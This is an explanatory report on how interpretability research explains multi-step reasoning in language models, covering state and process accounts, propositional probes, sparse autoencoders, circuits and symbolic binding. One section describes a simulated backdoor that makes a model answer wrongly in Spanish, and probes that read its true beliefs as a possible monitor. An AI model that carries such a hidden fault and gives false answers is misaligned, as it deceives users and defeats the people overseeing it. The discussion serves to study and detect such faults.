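# States or processes: how to explain multi-step reasoning inside neural networks

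## What a language model computes during a multi-step problem, and two ways to explain it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. These models solve problems that take a person several steps, such as sums, plans, or questions whose answer depends on the answer to another question. Interpretability research tries to explain how they do this in terms people can follow. The people who build a network can inspect every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabeled and there is more than one way to interpret them. A state account describes what the model represents at each step toward its answer, while a process account describes the operations that turn one step into the next. Researchers and philosophers disagree about which of these a good explanation needs, and in particular whether it needs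 states that resemble sentences.

A standard example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A person reaches the answer, Austin, by first identifying the state as Texas. Texas does not appear in the question, and an unstated item like this is called a bridge entity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a version of this question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

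### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each word of the Dallas question as one token and the question mark as another. Each token has an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) stored in a table. "Dallas" starts out with the same embedding in every text, and the network's layers then refine it according to context (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

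From then on, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so what it adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it out. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation, or hidden state.

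The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads working in parallel. A head first computes a value vector v_j for each token j. For the receiving position i, it then forms the weighted sum r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the weight A_ij determines how much token j contributes to position i. Finally, it multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the weights A_ij depend on the text. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through many neurons.

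In models of this family, an attention head can only draw on its own position and earlier ones. The word "capital" comes before "Dallas" in the question, so the vector over "capital" cannot contain information about the city, however many layers the model has. The model can therefore combine "capital" with Texas only at "Dallas" or a later token. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry. These scores become probabilities, and ideally "Austin" gets the highest one.

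Each run of the network outputs a single token. The program appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. If the model answers "Austin" immediately, all the steps from Dallas to Austin take place in its activations. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit reasoning. The model may instead write "Dallas is in Texas" before naming the capital. Text like this before the answer is a chain of thought, and the survey calls this way of working explicit reasoning.

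The two differ partly in how results move between layers. Within one pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. When the model writes "Texas", the word returns to the first layer as an embedding, and every layer is available for the next step. Pan and colleagues therefore describe the written steps as an external memory.

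### Two explanations of the same run

Suppose the model answers "Austin" without writing anything first. A state account of that run lists what the model represents, in order. Somewhere in the middle layers, at "Dallas" or just after it, the activation represents Texas. In later layers it represents Austin as the word to produce next, and the model then outputs that word. A stronger version of the account lists propositions, which are things that can be true or false. In this version, the model represents that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. This is a stronger claim because Texas by itself is neither true nor false, and an activation could represent Texas without representing any fact about Dallas.

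Neither list explains how the model got from Dallas to Texas, or shows whether it used Texas to get to Austin. The list of the model's states would be the same even if the word "Dallas" always made the model represent Texas, but the answer came from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, without using the Texas part of the activation.

A process account describes the steps by which the network gets from the prompt to the answer. It might go as follows: at the position of "Dallas", certain MLP layers take the vector X and add a vector Y; an attention head carries Y to the last position; there, other components take Y together with a trace of the word "capital" and add a vector Z, which the unembedding matrix turns into "Austin". If this account is right, a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" is not the sole route to the answer. But the account doesn't mention what X, Y and Z are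 about, and one can state and check it without knowing that Y has to do with Texas. A printout of every matrix in the network would also be a process account. It would predict each output exactly but help almost nobody understand the computation.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs and goals. But he objects that it may be too hard for humans to understand, doesn't show why the system acted as it did, and may miss generalisations. For example, Houston, El Paso and Lubbock also lead to Austin, and "because they are in Texas" explains all of these cases. An account that uses only vectors has to list each city separately as ending up near Y, and doesn't explain why these cities belong together.

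In practice, researchers mix the two kinds of explanation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) summarizes the mechanism behind this question by saying that the model first recalls the state, then maps it to its capital. "Recalls" and "maps" name operations, and "the state" names something represented. Few researchers would want to give up either kind of description, but they disagree about how much each explains and what the states have to be like.

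### Three things "sentence-like" can mean

One might call a state sentence-like because a sentence can express what it represents, and the state is true or false depending on whether that sentence is. A road map is sentence-like in this way but in few others. A map that puts Dallas in Oklahoma is wrong in the same way as the sentence "Dallas is in Oklahoma", but it has no subject, no predicate and no part that means "in". Chalmers counts a mouse's map-like representation of places, and even a thermostat's registering that the temperature is now 60 degrees, as states with content. He suggests that one can specify such content without a sentence structure, for instance as a set of possible worlds (roughly, all the ways the world could be that would make the map accurate).

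A different claim is that the state is structured like a sentence. Its parts recur in other states, and a syntax combines them, so the role of each part matters. Millière and Buckner use the pair "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", which have the same parts in different roles. Anyone who understands one can understand the other. The language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975, holds that thinking operates on internal symbols with this kind of syntax.

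A state can have syntactic structure without having content. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. A parsing program that stores a tree for it, with the noun phrase on one branch and the verb phrase on the other, is in a state that has a full syntax but no content that could be true or false. (Some would say that the sentence is false rather than meaningless. A formula in an uninterpreted calculus is a less disputable example.) The parser also need not print any of this.

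A model also writes literal sentences in its chain of thought. A useful example here is Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges and printing the stored reply. Asked about Dallas, it could print "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". English readers find syntax and content in that sentence, but the machine passed through no state that represented where Dallas is, and it assembled nothing from parts.

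Blockhead is imaginary, but a small real model resembles it. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so T = W_U W_E. Such a model can at best match how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". If its training text contained the right word pairs, it would eventually produce "Dallas is in Texas", but it would produce "Texas" from the word "in" alone. Full-sized models are not like this. Millière and Buckner point out that they produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. The example proves only that a model can write a step without having computed that step internally.

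For the Dallas question, asking whether the model thinks that Dallas is in Texas can mean at least three things. The first is whether some activation carries that information, in any form. The second is whether that activation has separable parts for Dallas, for Texas and for the relation between them, which also appear in other roles elsewhere. The third is whether the model writes the sentence down, and if it does, whether its answer depended on that sentence. A yes to any one of these leaves the other two open, and people cause a fair amount of confusion by offering evidence for one as evidence for another.

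### Probes, interventions, sparse autoencoders and circuits

To find out which states and operations a real model has, researchers rely on a handful of methods.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. To look for Texas, a researcher would collect activations from many prompts that mention American cities, train the probe to name the state, and then test it on cities left out of the training data. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a readable form, but the model might not use that information to produce its output.

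Testing whether the model uses an intermediate step requires an intervention, which means changing activations to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. If the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, then replacing the Texas part of the activation with the corresponding part for California should make it answer "Sacramento". If it links Dallas directly to Austin, the replacement should have little effect.

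A sparse autoencoder is less restricted than a probe, which can find only what somebody thought to look for. It is a separate two-layer network that learns to reproduce the model's activations while keeping nearly all the units in its middle layer at zero. The few units that are active on a given text often have a recognisable theme. Chalmers discusses one autoencoder that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million units, about a hundred of which are active at a time. One unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of all the units seem to be interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. The result is mostly a list of concepts. It might well include a unit for Texas, but it could not include a separate unit for every fact about Texas.

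Probes and sparse autoencoders are mainly ways of finding states. Circuits belong to process explanations. A circuit is a set of connected network components, such as attention heads and neurons, that together carry out a computation. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit for the Dallas question have to identify which components matter, how they connect, and what each contributes. Researchers can use interventions to test claims about both states and processes, because they can change what a component passes on as well as what an activation represents.

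### Marr's levels and the four positions

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study any information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical realisation of those representations and procedures. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies these levels to language models and uses "implementation" to mean the network's units and weights.

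For the Dallas question, the computational level describes a function from the name of a city to the capital of its state. Many algorithms compute that function. One finds the state and then its capital, and another looks up the capital in a table that pairs each city directly with a capital. The particular heads and neurons are a level below the algorithms, and the chips are below those.

States and processes both appear at the middle level because it is hard to specify one without the other. Adding in columns and carrying the one works for decimal digits but not for Roman numerals, so describing the procedure also tells you something about the symbols. Likewise, describing a step as "look up the capital of the state" implies that something in the model represents the state in a form the lookup can use. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides the work along this line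 into "semantic interpretation", the study of representations, and "algorithmic interpretation", the study of algorithms.

Circuits are harder to assign to a level. Ku and colleagues place both circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025), which calls for the field to prioritize the algorithmic level, uses circuit analysis to test hypotheses about algorithms. Both can be right, because a list of heads and weights describes the implementation, but it becomes part of an algorithmic account once somebody explains what each component does in terms that could also apply to a network with different weights.

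*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic explanations of these networks can still be useful at the computational level even if the right explanation at the algorithmic level is not symbolic. It also notes that the networks learn to approximate symbolic systems such as language, code and mathematics. On that view, "Dallas is in Texas, the capital of Texas is Austin, therefore Austin" could be a correct description of what the model works out, even if the model contains no symbols.

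This report refers repeatedly to four positions on what an explanation of multi-step reasoning needs. Chalmers wants to explain a model by its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and credences (degrees of belief), and does not require the underlying states to have the form of sentences. Defenders of symbolic structure hold that the states must have parts and a syntax, which activation vectors may well provide, and that the steps of reasoning must depend on that structure. Eberle and colleagues put the process first and hold that understanding a model means knowing the algorithms it has learned and the simpler operations that make them up. The fourth position locates the reasoning in the written chain of thought. Wang (2026) states this as a hypothesis in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, but argues that latent trajectories, the sequences of activations that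 carry intermediate results, are the better default.

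## Explaining a model by its beliefs, goals and credences

People who ask what an AI system is thinking usually want to know what it is trying to do and what it takes to be true. Someone checking a bank's loan software, for instance, would care whether the software merely registers that banks often reject members of some group, or has the goal of rejecting them. Chalmers thinks researchers should answer such questions the way people explain one another, by attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. He calls this programme propositional interpretability. For the Dallas question, it would mean finding out whether the model judges that Dallas is in Texas, and with what credence.

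### Why a list of active concepts is not enough

A sparse autoencoder might show that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model. As Chalmers points out, the model could then be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The list of concepts would still be ambiguous if it included "not", since "Kill the rats, not the humans" and "Kill the humans, not the rats" contain the same concepts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how the concepts combine.

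An explanation also has to identify the model's attitude to the proposition. In Chalmers's example, a model that represents "Australians are unsuccessful" might believe it, give it some probability, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal, and it would behave very differently in each case. He expects that researchers will have to refine or replace everyday categories like belief and desire to fit AI systems well. He defines a wider class, "generalized propositional attitudes", that a system can have without having a mind, which lets him set aside the dispute over whether language models really believe anything.

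None of this requires a language of thought, and map-like representations count as generalized attitudes too. Chalmers also describes himself as a pluralist about explanation, so he can grant that algorithmic accounts often predict better.

### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a concrete goal for the programme. A thought logger would be a separate system that takes in computational facts about an AI system, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and produces a running list of the AI system's attitudes. In his example, the log for a chess program starts with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

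A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible. If a system believes p, it arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list would never end. Chalmers therefore distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, which are inactive most of the time. For example, a sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. A log could leave out the dispositional attitudes, or a researcher could search for those that meet some criterion.

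He describes two extensions. Reason logging would link earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. In the chess log, it would link the goal of winning and the judgement about f8 to the goal of moving there. Mechanism logging would add the internal components responsible for each attitude, such as the attention heads and MLP layers that produced the 0.8. The plain log is a state account, but with both extensions it would also contain much of a process account.

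Nobody has built a thought logger. Chalmers expects the work to take decades and says the field has no broad and reliable techniques for it yet. Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. A researcher can train a probe for beliefs by checking which statements are true in some small world, but there is no similar list of correct answers for a model's goals.

### Information and use

To write a log, a researcher also needs a rule for deciding what an activation represents. Chalmers finds two ideas in most philosophical theories of mental content. According to the information criterion, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training or evolution. Edge-detecting neurons, for example, represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are present. According to the use criterion, a state represents something if it drives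 further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Roughly speaking, researchers can use probes to test for information and interventions to test for use.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) gives an example of information that a model contains but does not use. Probes on a language model's activations classified the name at the end of a message as a man's or a woman's with an accuracy of up to 0.717 (chance is 0.5), but the name had no effect on the model's reply. Features of the writing style, which probes detected with an accuracy of up to 0.988, did affect the reply. By the information criterion alone, a log of the model's beliefs would include the writer's gender, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it influenced what the model wrote.

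Relying on use alone also causes problems. Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on the model GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They garbled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the answer disappeared, then restored the original activations a piece at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer were especially important. When they retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also started advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. That advice suggests a changed belief, but the edited model still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed the completion for one wording but not the other, and a belief about where the tower stands should affect both.

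Chalmers thinks that information explains a state's content well for perception and that use works better for abstract concepts such as democracy, though use often leaves open which of several contents a state has. Many theories now combine the two. Kenneth Li and colleagues also combined them in an experiment on a network they trained on the board game Othello. They could detect with probes, from the network's activations, whether square e4 had a black tile. When they changed the activation to the pattern for a white tile, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white tile there.

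### From words to propositions in four steps

Training a separate probe for every proposition becomes impractical, because the number of propositions grows much faster than the number of concepts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoided this by probing for the concepts and then working out which ones go together. They used short texts about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. With 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods, there are 4,260 propositions but only 131 concepts. They probed Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 40 layers and 5,120-dimensional activations.

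The first step is the name probe. It has one vector for each name, which is the average activation for that name minus the average over all names. The probe takes the dot product of each vector with the activation at a given token and picks the name with the highest score. If no score exceeds a threshold, it classifies the token as carrying no name. The country, food and occupation probes work the same way, and all four probes read layer 20.

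For the text "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", these probes find two names and two countries, but not who lives where. The binding step relies on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that the activation at such a token is roughly a sum of two vectors:

Z = f(word) + b(k)

The vector f depends on the word, and b depends on the group k that the word belongs to. Greg and Peru are in group k = 0, and Laura and Italy are in group k = 1. If the b vectors of Greg and Laura are swapped, the model answers that Greg lives in Italy.

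To use this in a probe, Feng and colleagues had to find the directions in activation space in which the b vectors lie. They first moved the b vectors of the two people to their midpoint, and did the same for the two countries. The model could then only guess who lived where, and gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5. Next they shifted the activations of the names along a direction x and those of the countries along a direction y, and measured the average probability F(x, y) of the right answer. If F rises above 0.5, then x and y carry matching information about binding. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇x∇yF, describes this effect for all pairs of directions at once. A singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions by strength, showed that the top 50 out of 5,120 were enough. The binding score for two tokens s and t is

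d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

where the columns of U are those 50 directions and S contains their strengths.

In the last step, a simple program assembles the propositions. For each country, food or occupation in the text, it picks the name with the highest binding score. Greg scores highest for Peru, so the program writes LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on new template texts, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each person. The table gives two measures for each test. The first is the number of propositions that the answer and the truth have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. The second is the share of texts in which all six propositions were right.

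| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Stories | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.55 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 / 0.40 | 0.78 / 0.26 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Stories, after the same instruction | 0.48 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.55 |
| Spanish stories, after the same instruction | 0.51 / 0.06 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
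| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.09 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 binding directions with random ones, the first measure fell to 0.33 on the template texts. Finding all the concepts but attaching half of them to the wrong person would give the same score, since three propositions would be right out of the nine that appear in either set. So the score depends heavily on the binding step.

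In the last four rows, the probes' readings of the text stayed mostly correct while the model's answers were wrong. This is less surprising when the model was instructed to answer the opposite, because it has to keep track of the right answer to avoid it. The last row shows a simulated backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker trains into a model. The prompt didn't include an instruction to answer wrongly, and every answer was wrong, yet the probes still recovered most of the facts. But they rarely got a whole text right, so a monitor built from them would make many mistakes.

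The probes did less well with gender stereotypes. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that stated the genders and occupations of two people. Both the model and the probes were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the gap was smaller for the probes. The researchers concluded that the bias acts partly when the model binds a gender to an occupation and partly when it answers a question about them, a distinction they could not have drawn from the answers alone.

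These probes carry out part of Chalmers's programme by recovering combinations of concepts, which a sparse autoencoder does not do. But they don't read the relation "lives in" from the activations. The program infers it because Peru is a country and, in these texts, the only relation people have to countries is living in them. The method could not distinguish "Greg lives in Peru" from "Greg has never lived in Peru" if the model binds the two words in both, so the "kill humans" problem recurs for combinations of concepts. The probes don't identify attitudes either, since a model could represent what a text claims without believing it. They also recovered only propositions that the text had stated, whereas in the Dallas question the model has to supply "Dallas is in Texas" itself.

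Feng and colleagues also note that, with three people, the binding score often failed to distinguish the second from the third, even though exchanging the 50-dimensional part of the activations between any two of them exchanged the model's answers. They suggested extending the method to richer relations and to facts that change during a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines changing facts with texts about seven boxes whose contents change. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, did not find the overall state of the boxes in the residual stream at the last token. This makes it less likely that a thought logger could copy an up-to-date summary of the situation from one place, but it doesn't refute the propositional probes, which read each fact at the words that express it.

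### Neurons as reasons for propositions

Another method starts from individual neurons and doesn't use binding. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) presents it as a first step towards Chalmers's programme. The method treats a neuron as a reason for some propositions and against others. A proposition here is a set of possible worlds, as Chalmers suggests for contents without sentence structure, and the worlds are examples from a dataset. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, each world is an image with its correct label, and the proposition "the image shows a 3" is the set of all examples labelled 3.

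The researchers run the network on every example and record the neuron's activation x_k in each world k. To find out what the neuron supports, they start from a probability for each world, multiply it by e to the power of x_k, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A have changed:

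D = ½ log [ (new odds of A) / (old odds of A) ]

Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, and A is true in two of them. If the neuron's activation is 1 in those two and −1 in the others, the odds of A rise from 1 to e², and D is 1. For a group of neurons, the same calculation uses the sum of their activations.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a small network that recognises digits. In one layer, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations far past the average in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different answer. Pushing it towards a particular digit worked only about 60% of the time for most digits.

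They also looked for neurons that support "the text is positive" in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, using sentences from film reviews. The model classified 91.2% of new sentences correctly. They then changed ten of the 896 numbers in the last layer, the five that most supported the answer and the five that most opposed it. This changed the model's answer from "positive" to "negative" in 97.9% of cases and from "negative" to "positive" in 98.6%.

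Hornischer and Leitgeb use both of Chalmers's criteria. The activations across the examples provide the information, and the interventions test whether the model uses it. But the model is about to choose its next word at the last layer, so units there may have more to do with the answer than with the judgement behind it. In a further test, similar interventions made the model's free text about the film *Titanic* more positive or more negative, which suggests that the units are not tied to the words of one answer.

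For multi-step reasoning, the method provides no way to choose which propositions belong in the log. Each neuron supports or opposes every set of examples to some degree, including sets that no one would name. Hornischer and Leitgeb note that the weights connect the neurons into a network of reasons, and ask whether it could be simplified into one that people can understand. That would be close to reason logging, but they leave it to future work, along with larger models and harder tasks.

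### Several sets of attitudes for one model

In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis took up a version of this problem when they asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires, Davidson from behaviour alone and Lewis from all the physical facts. Their answers are forms of interpretivism, which Chalmers describes in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* as the view that a subject has whatever mental states best rationalise its actions, given certain constraints. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, objects that several incompatible sets of attitudes may rationalise the same actions equally well. If so, a thought log would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand, and there might be no single correct log.

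The chess program illustrates the worry. Its move to f8 makes sense if it wants to win and thinks the move will win, but makes just as much sense if it wants to lose and thinks the move will lose. The second interpretation fits every move the program will ever make, as long as we reverse the goal and all the judgements together.

Chalmers can reply to this example because his logger may look inside the program and use the information criterion. If an activation is high in winning positions, it's a poor candidate for the belief that the position is lost. But this reply only helps against interpretations that make most of the beliefs false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give harder cases. A probe that seems to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true might be detecting whether experts widely believe it, since the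 two labels agree on nearly every statement in a typical dataset. In the Othello network, researchers get very different results depending on whether they label the tiles as black and white or as the player's own and the opponent's.

These cases seem less serious than the abstract's conclusion suggests, at least for some purposes. Someone who finds statements on which truth and expert opinion differ can test which of them the probe follows. The Othello labels describe the same board, and a person can convert one into the other by knowing whose turn it is. What remains is a risk that the log contains the concepts researchers thought to test for and not the ones the model uses. The abstract itself offers two ways out, which are to give up interpretivism or to defend constraints strict enough to single out one set of attitudes. Chalmers doesn't need interpretivism, since he draws on several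 theories of content, but he admits that nobody has a complete one. (Researchers who look for circuits have a similar problem when more than one circuit fits the same model.)

### Two networks with the same log

Another objection is that a log can omit how a network reaches its answer, even when every entry is correct. One network might store the statement "Dallas is in Texas or in Ohio" in its weights and look it up when asked. Another might store only "Dallas is in Texas", and when asked, look up where Dallas is and then apply a general circuit for "or". Both answer yes. On Chalmers's account of dispositional belief, both believed the statement all along, and a log would describe them identically.

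The two networks will behave differently in other cases. Asked whether Dallas is in Texas or Peru, the second network can work out the answer, while the first may have nothing to look up. If an engineer edits the second network so that it places Dallas in Oklahoma, it will stop agreeing that the city is in Texas or Ohio. The first network will keep agreeing until someone edits that statement too. To predict either outcome, a researcher needs to know how the network reaches its answer.

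Repairing the definition by counting a belief as dispositional only if the network can make it active with limited computation would require describing the circuit to measure that computation, and the circuit already shows the difference between the networks. A better reply for Chalmers is to log occurrent attitudes along with the reasons for them. The second network's log would then contain the judgement that Dallas is in Texas, with a link from it to the answer, while the first network's log would contain only the answer. This works if the network has an identifiable state for the intermediate judgement. Much of the log's predictive value would then come from the links, and finding them requires the same interventions on the network's components that a process account requires.

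### Attitudes and behaviour

Friedman and Duede mainly object that researchers look inside models too soon. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Suppose a user writes, "For this exercise, assume that Dallas is in Oklahoma." A probe might find Oklahoma in the activations at "Dallas", and an intervention might show that the model's answer depends on it. These results would meet both of Chalmers's criteria, but the model may have accepted the statement without believing it. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance varies with what is at stake.

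They therefore want researchers to start by studying behaviour across many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, the tools available to the model and how much of the earlier conversation it is given. Only then would it be clear what the internal states have to explain. They compare this to studying flight, where someone who had only an ostrich feather would not guess that birds fly. They also cite a probe for truth that worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, though they grant that later probes have overcome many such problems.

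Chalmers could accept most of this. The use criterion already refers to behaviour, and his programme allows a researcher to test a state in a hundred contexts instead of one. He would resist the idea that behaviour could supply most of the evidence for a model's beliefs. The backdoored model of Feng and colleagues gives each side some support. Anyone who judged it by its answers to Spanish questions would have attributed false beliefs to it about every person in the stories, and the probes would have corrected most of these attributions. But its training targeted Spanish, so an observer might have caught the fault by asking the same questions in English, without examining the model's internals.

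## Symbolic structure inside activation vectors

Chalmers allows a model's beliefs to take any form, as long as their contents can be true or false. Defenders of symbolic structure think the form matters, and their main argument is based on which thoughts people can have. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The language of thought hypothesis explains this easily, since it holds that the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different places.

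### Why systematic thought seems to need symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of thought systematicity, and they explain it by comparing two ways of learning English. Someone who memorises a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent of the others. Native speakers never have such gaps, because they know that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase can make a sentence, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. So anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John" and "John loves John".

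Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against connectionism, the approach of modelling thought with networks of simple units and weighted connections. Today's language models descend from it. Connectionists agreed that a network's states represent things. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these states had no syntactic parts, so a network's state for "John loves the girl" needn't have any more in common with its state for "the girl loves John" than the word "rabbit" has with the word "tree". They distinguished this from a claim about content. Both sides can agree that the thought "P and Q" includes the thought P, and still disagree about whether the state that represents "P and Q" has a part that represents P.

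An older argument for symbols starts from productivity, the apparent ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. It holds that a finite mind could do this only by building the meanings of long sentences from the meanings of their parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have this ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed such failures on limited memory, and noted that people easily follow a long sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they preferred to argue from systematicity, because that argument doesn't assume unlimited abilities.

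They also accept that a network can carry out a symbolic program. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity with networks, connectionism is an inadequate theory of thought. If they explain it by having networks implement a language of thought, connectionism describes the hardware that the language of thought runs on and isn't an alternative to it.

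*Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* objects that the argument from systematicity is an invalid inference to the best explanation. The argument does seem to have a gap, since a symbolic program whose rules allow "John" only before the verb would have a syntax without being systematic. Symbols make systematicity possible, but something else has to explain why the rules are general. The argument is also about people, so researchers have to test separately whether a given language model is systematic.

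### How a vector can keep track of who does what

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which grew out of a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Paul Smolensky showed that vectors can represent structures such as sentences and trees without a separate region of the network for each position. Many networks of the time used separate regions. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time and had a different pool of input units for each position.

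Without separate regions, a network has to solve the binding problem, which is how to represent which element belongs in which position. Suppose a network represents "cats" by the vector (2, 1) and "dogs" by (1, 3). The simplest way to represent both in one vector is to add them, which gives (3, 4). But this is the result for "cats chase dogs" and also for "dogs chase cats". (We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both.)

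In Smolensky's terms, the words are fillers and the positions are roles. Each role gets a vector too, say (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. To bind a filler f to a role r, we take the tensor product f ⊗ r, which multiplies every number in f by every number in r. With vectors, this produces a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is f_i × r_j. Binding cats to the subject role gives a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). Binding dogs to the object role gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). Their sum represents the whole sentence:

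| Sentence | Plain sum | First row of matrix | Second row of matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

The matrices differ, so the code preserves who chases whom. The code also lets a network look up the filler of a role, an operation called unbinding. Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by the subject vector (1, 0) gives (2, 1), the vector for cats, and multiplying it by the object vector gives (1, 3), the vector for dogs.

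The example is unusually tidy because each word occupies one column of the matrix. With the role vectors (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object, "cats chase dogs" becomes the matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). No row or column is the vector for cats or dogs, but multiplying the matrix by (½, ½) still gives (2, 1), the vector for cats, and multiplying it by (½, −½) gives (1, 3), the vector for dogs. Unbinding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A network with fewer dimensions than roles can't meet this condition, though it may still recover the fillers with good accuracy.

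An activation in a real network is a single list of numbers, often of a size that doesn't match any convenient matrix. The general formula therefore includes a further step, which turns the summed matrix into a vector of the right length:

E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The sum is over every filler-role pair in the structure. The matrix W can stretch, rotate and compress the result, and the fixed vector b shifts it. After this step, the numbers may look meaningless to a person, even though the code is as regular as before.

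The formula leaves open what the roles are. For the string "aba", they might be first, second and third place, or each letter's role might be the pair of symbols on either side of it. Smolensky notes that the latter scheme can't distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa", because both contain the same set of bindings. (The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues rely on a different kind of binding, which adds a shared group vector to each word.)

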